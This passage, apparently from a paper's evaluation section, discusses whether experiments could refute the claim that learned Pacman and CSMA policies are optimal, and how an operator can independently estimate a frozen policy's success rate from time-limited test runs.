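6. *Could the experiments have shown that the claim was false?* They could have revealed a policy that was clearly bad, but not one that was slightly suboptimal. The measured success rates were 0.54 on Pacman and 0.49 on CSMA, where the best possible values are 0.55 and 0.50. Sampling error could explain these gaps, and so could policies that fall slightly short of the best.

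7. *What can the operator check independently?* The operator can freeze the policy from any stage and test it on fresh runs with a time limit. With 9,701 runs, the operator can estimate its success rate within that limit to within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, whether or not the theorem applies. This is enough to decide whether the policy is good enough for a task of that length, but it doesn't show that the policy is optimal.
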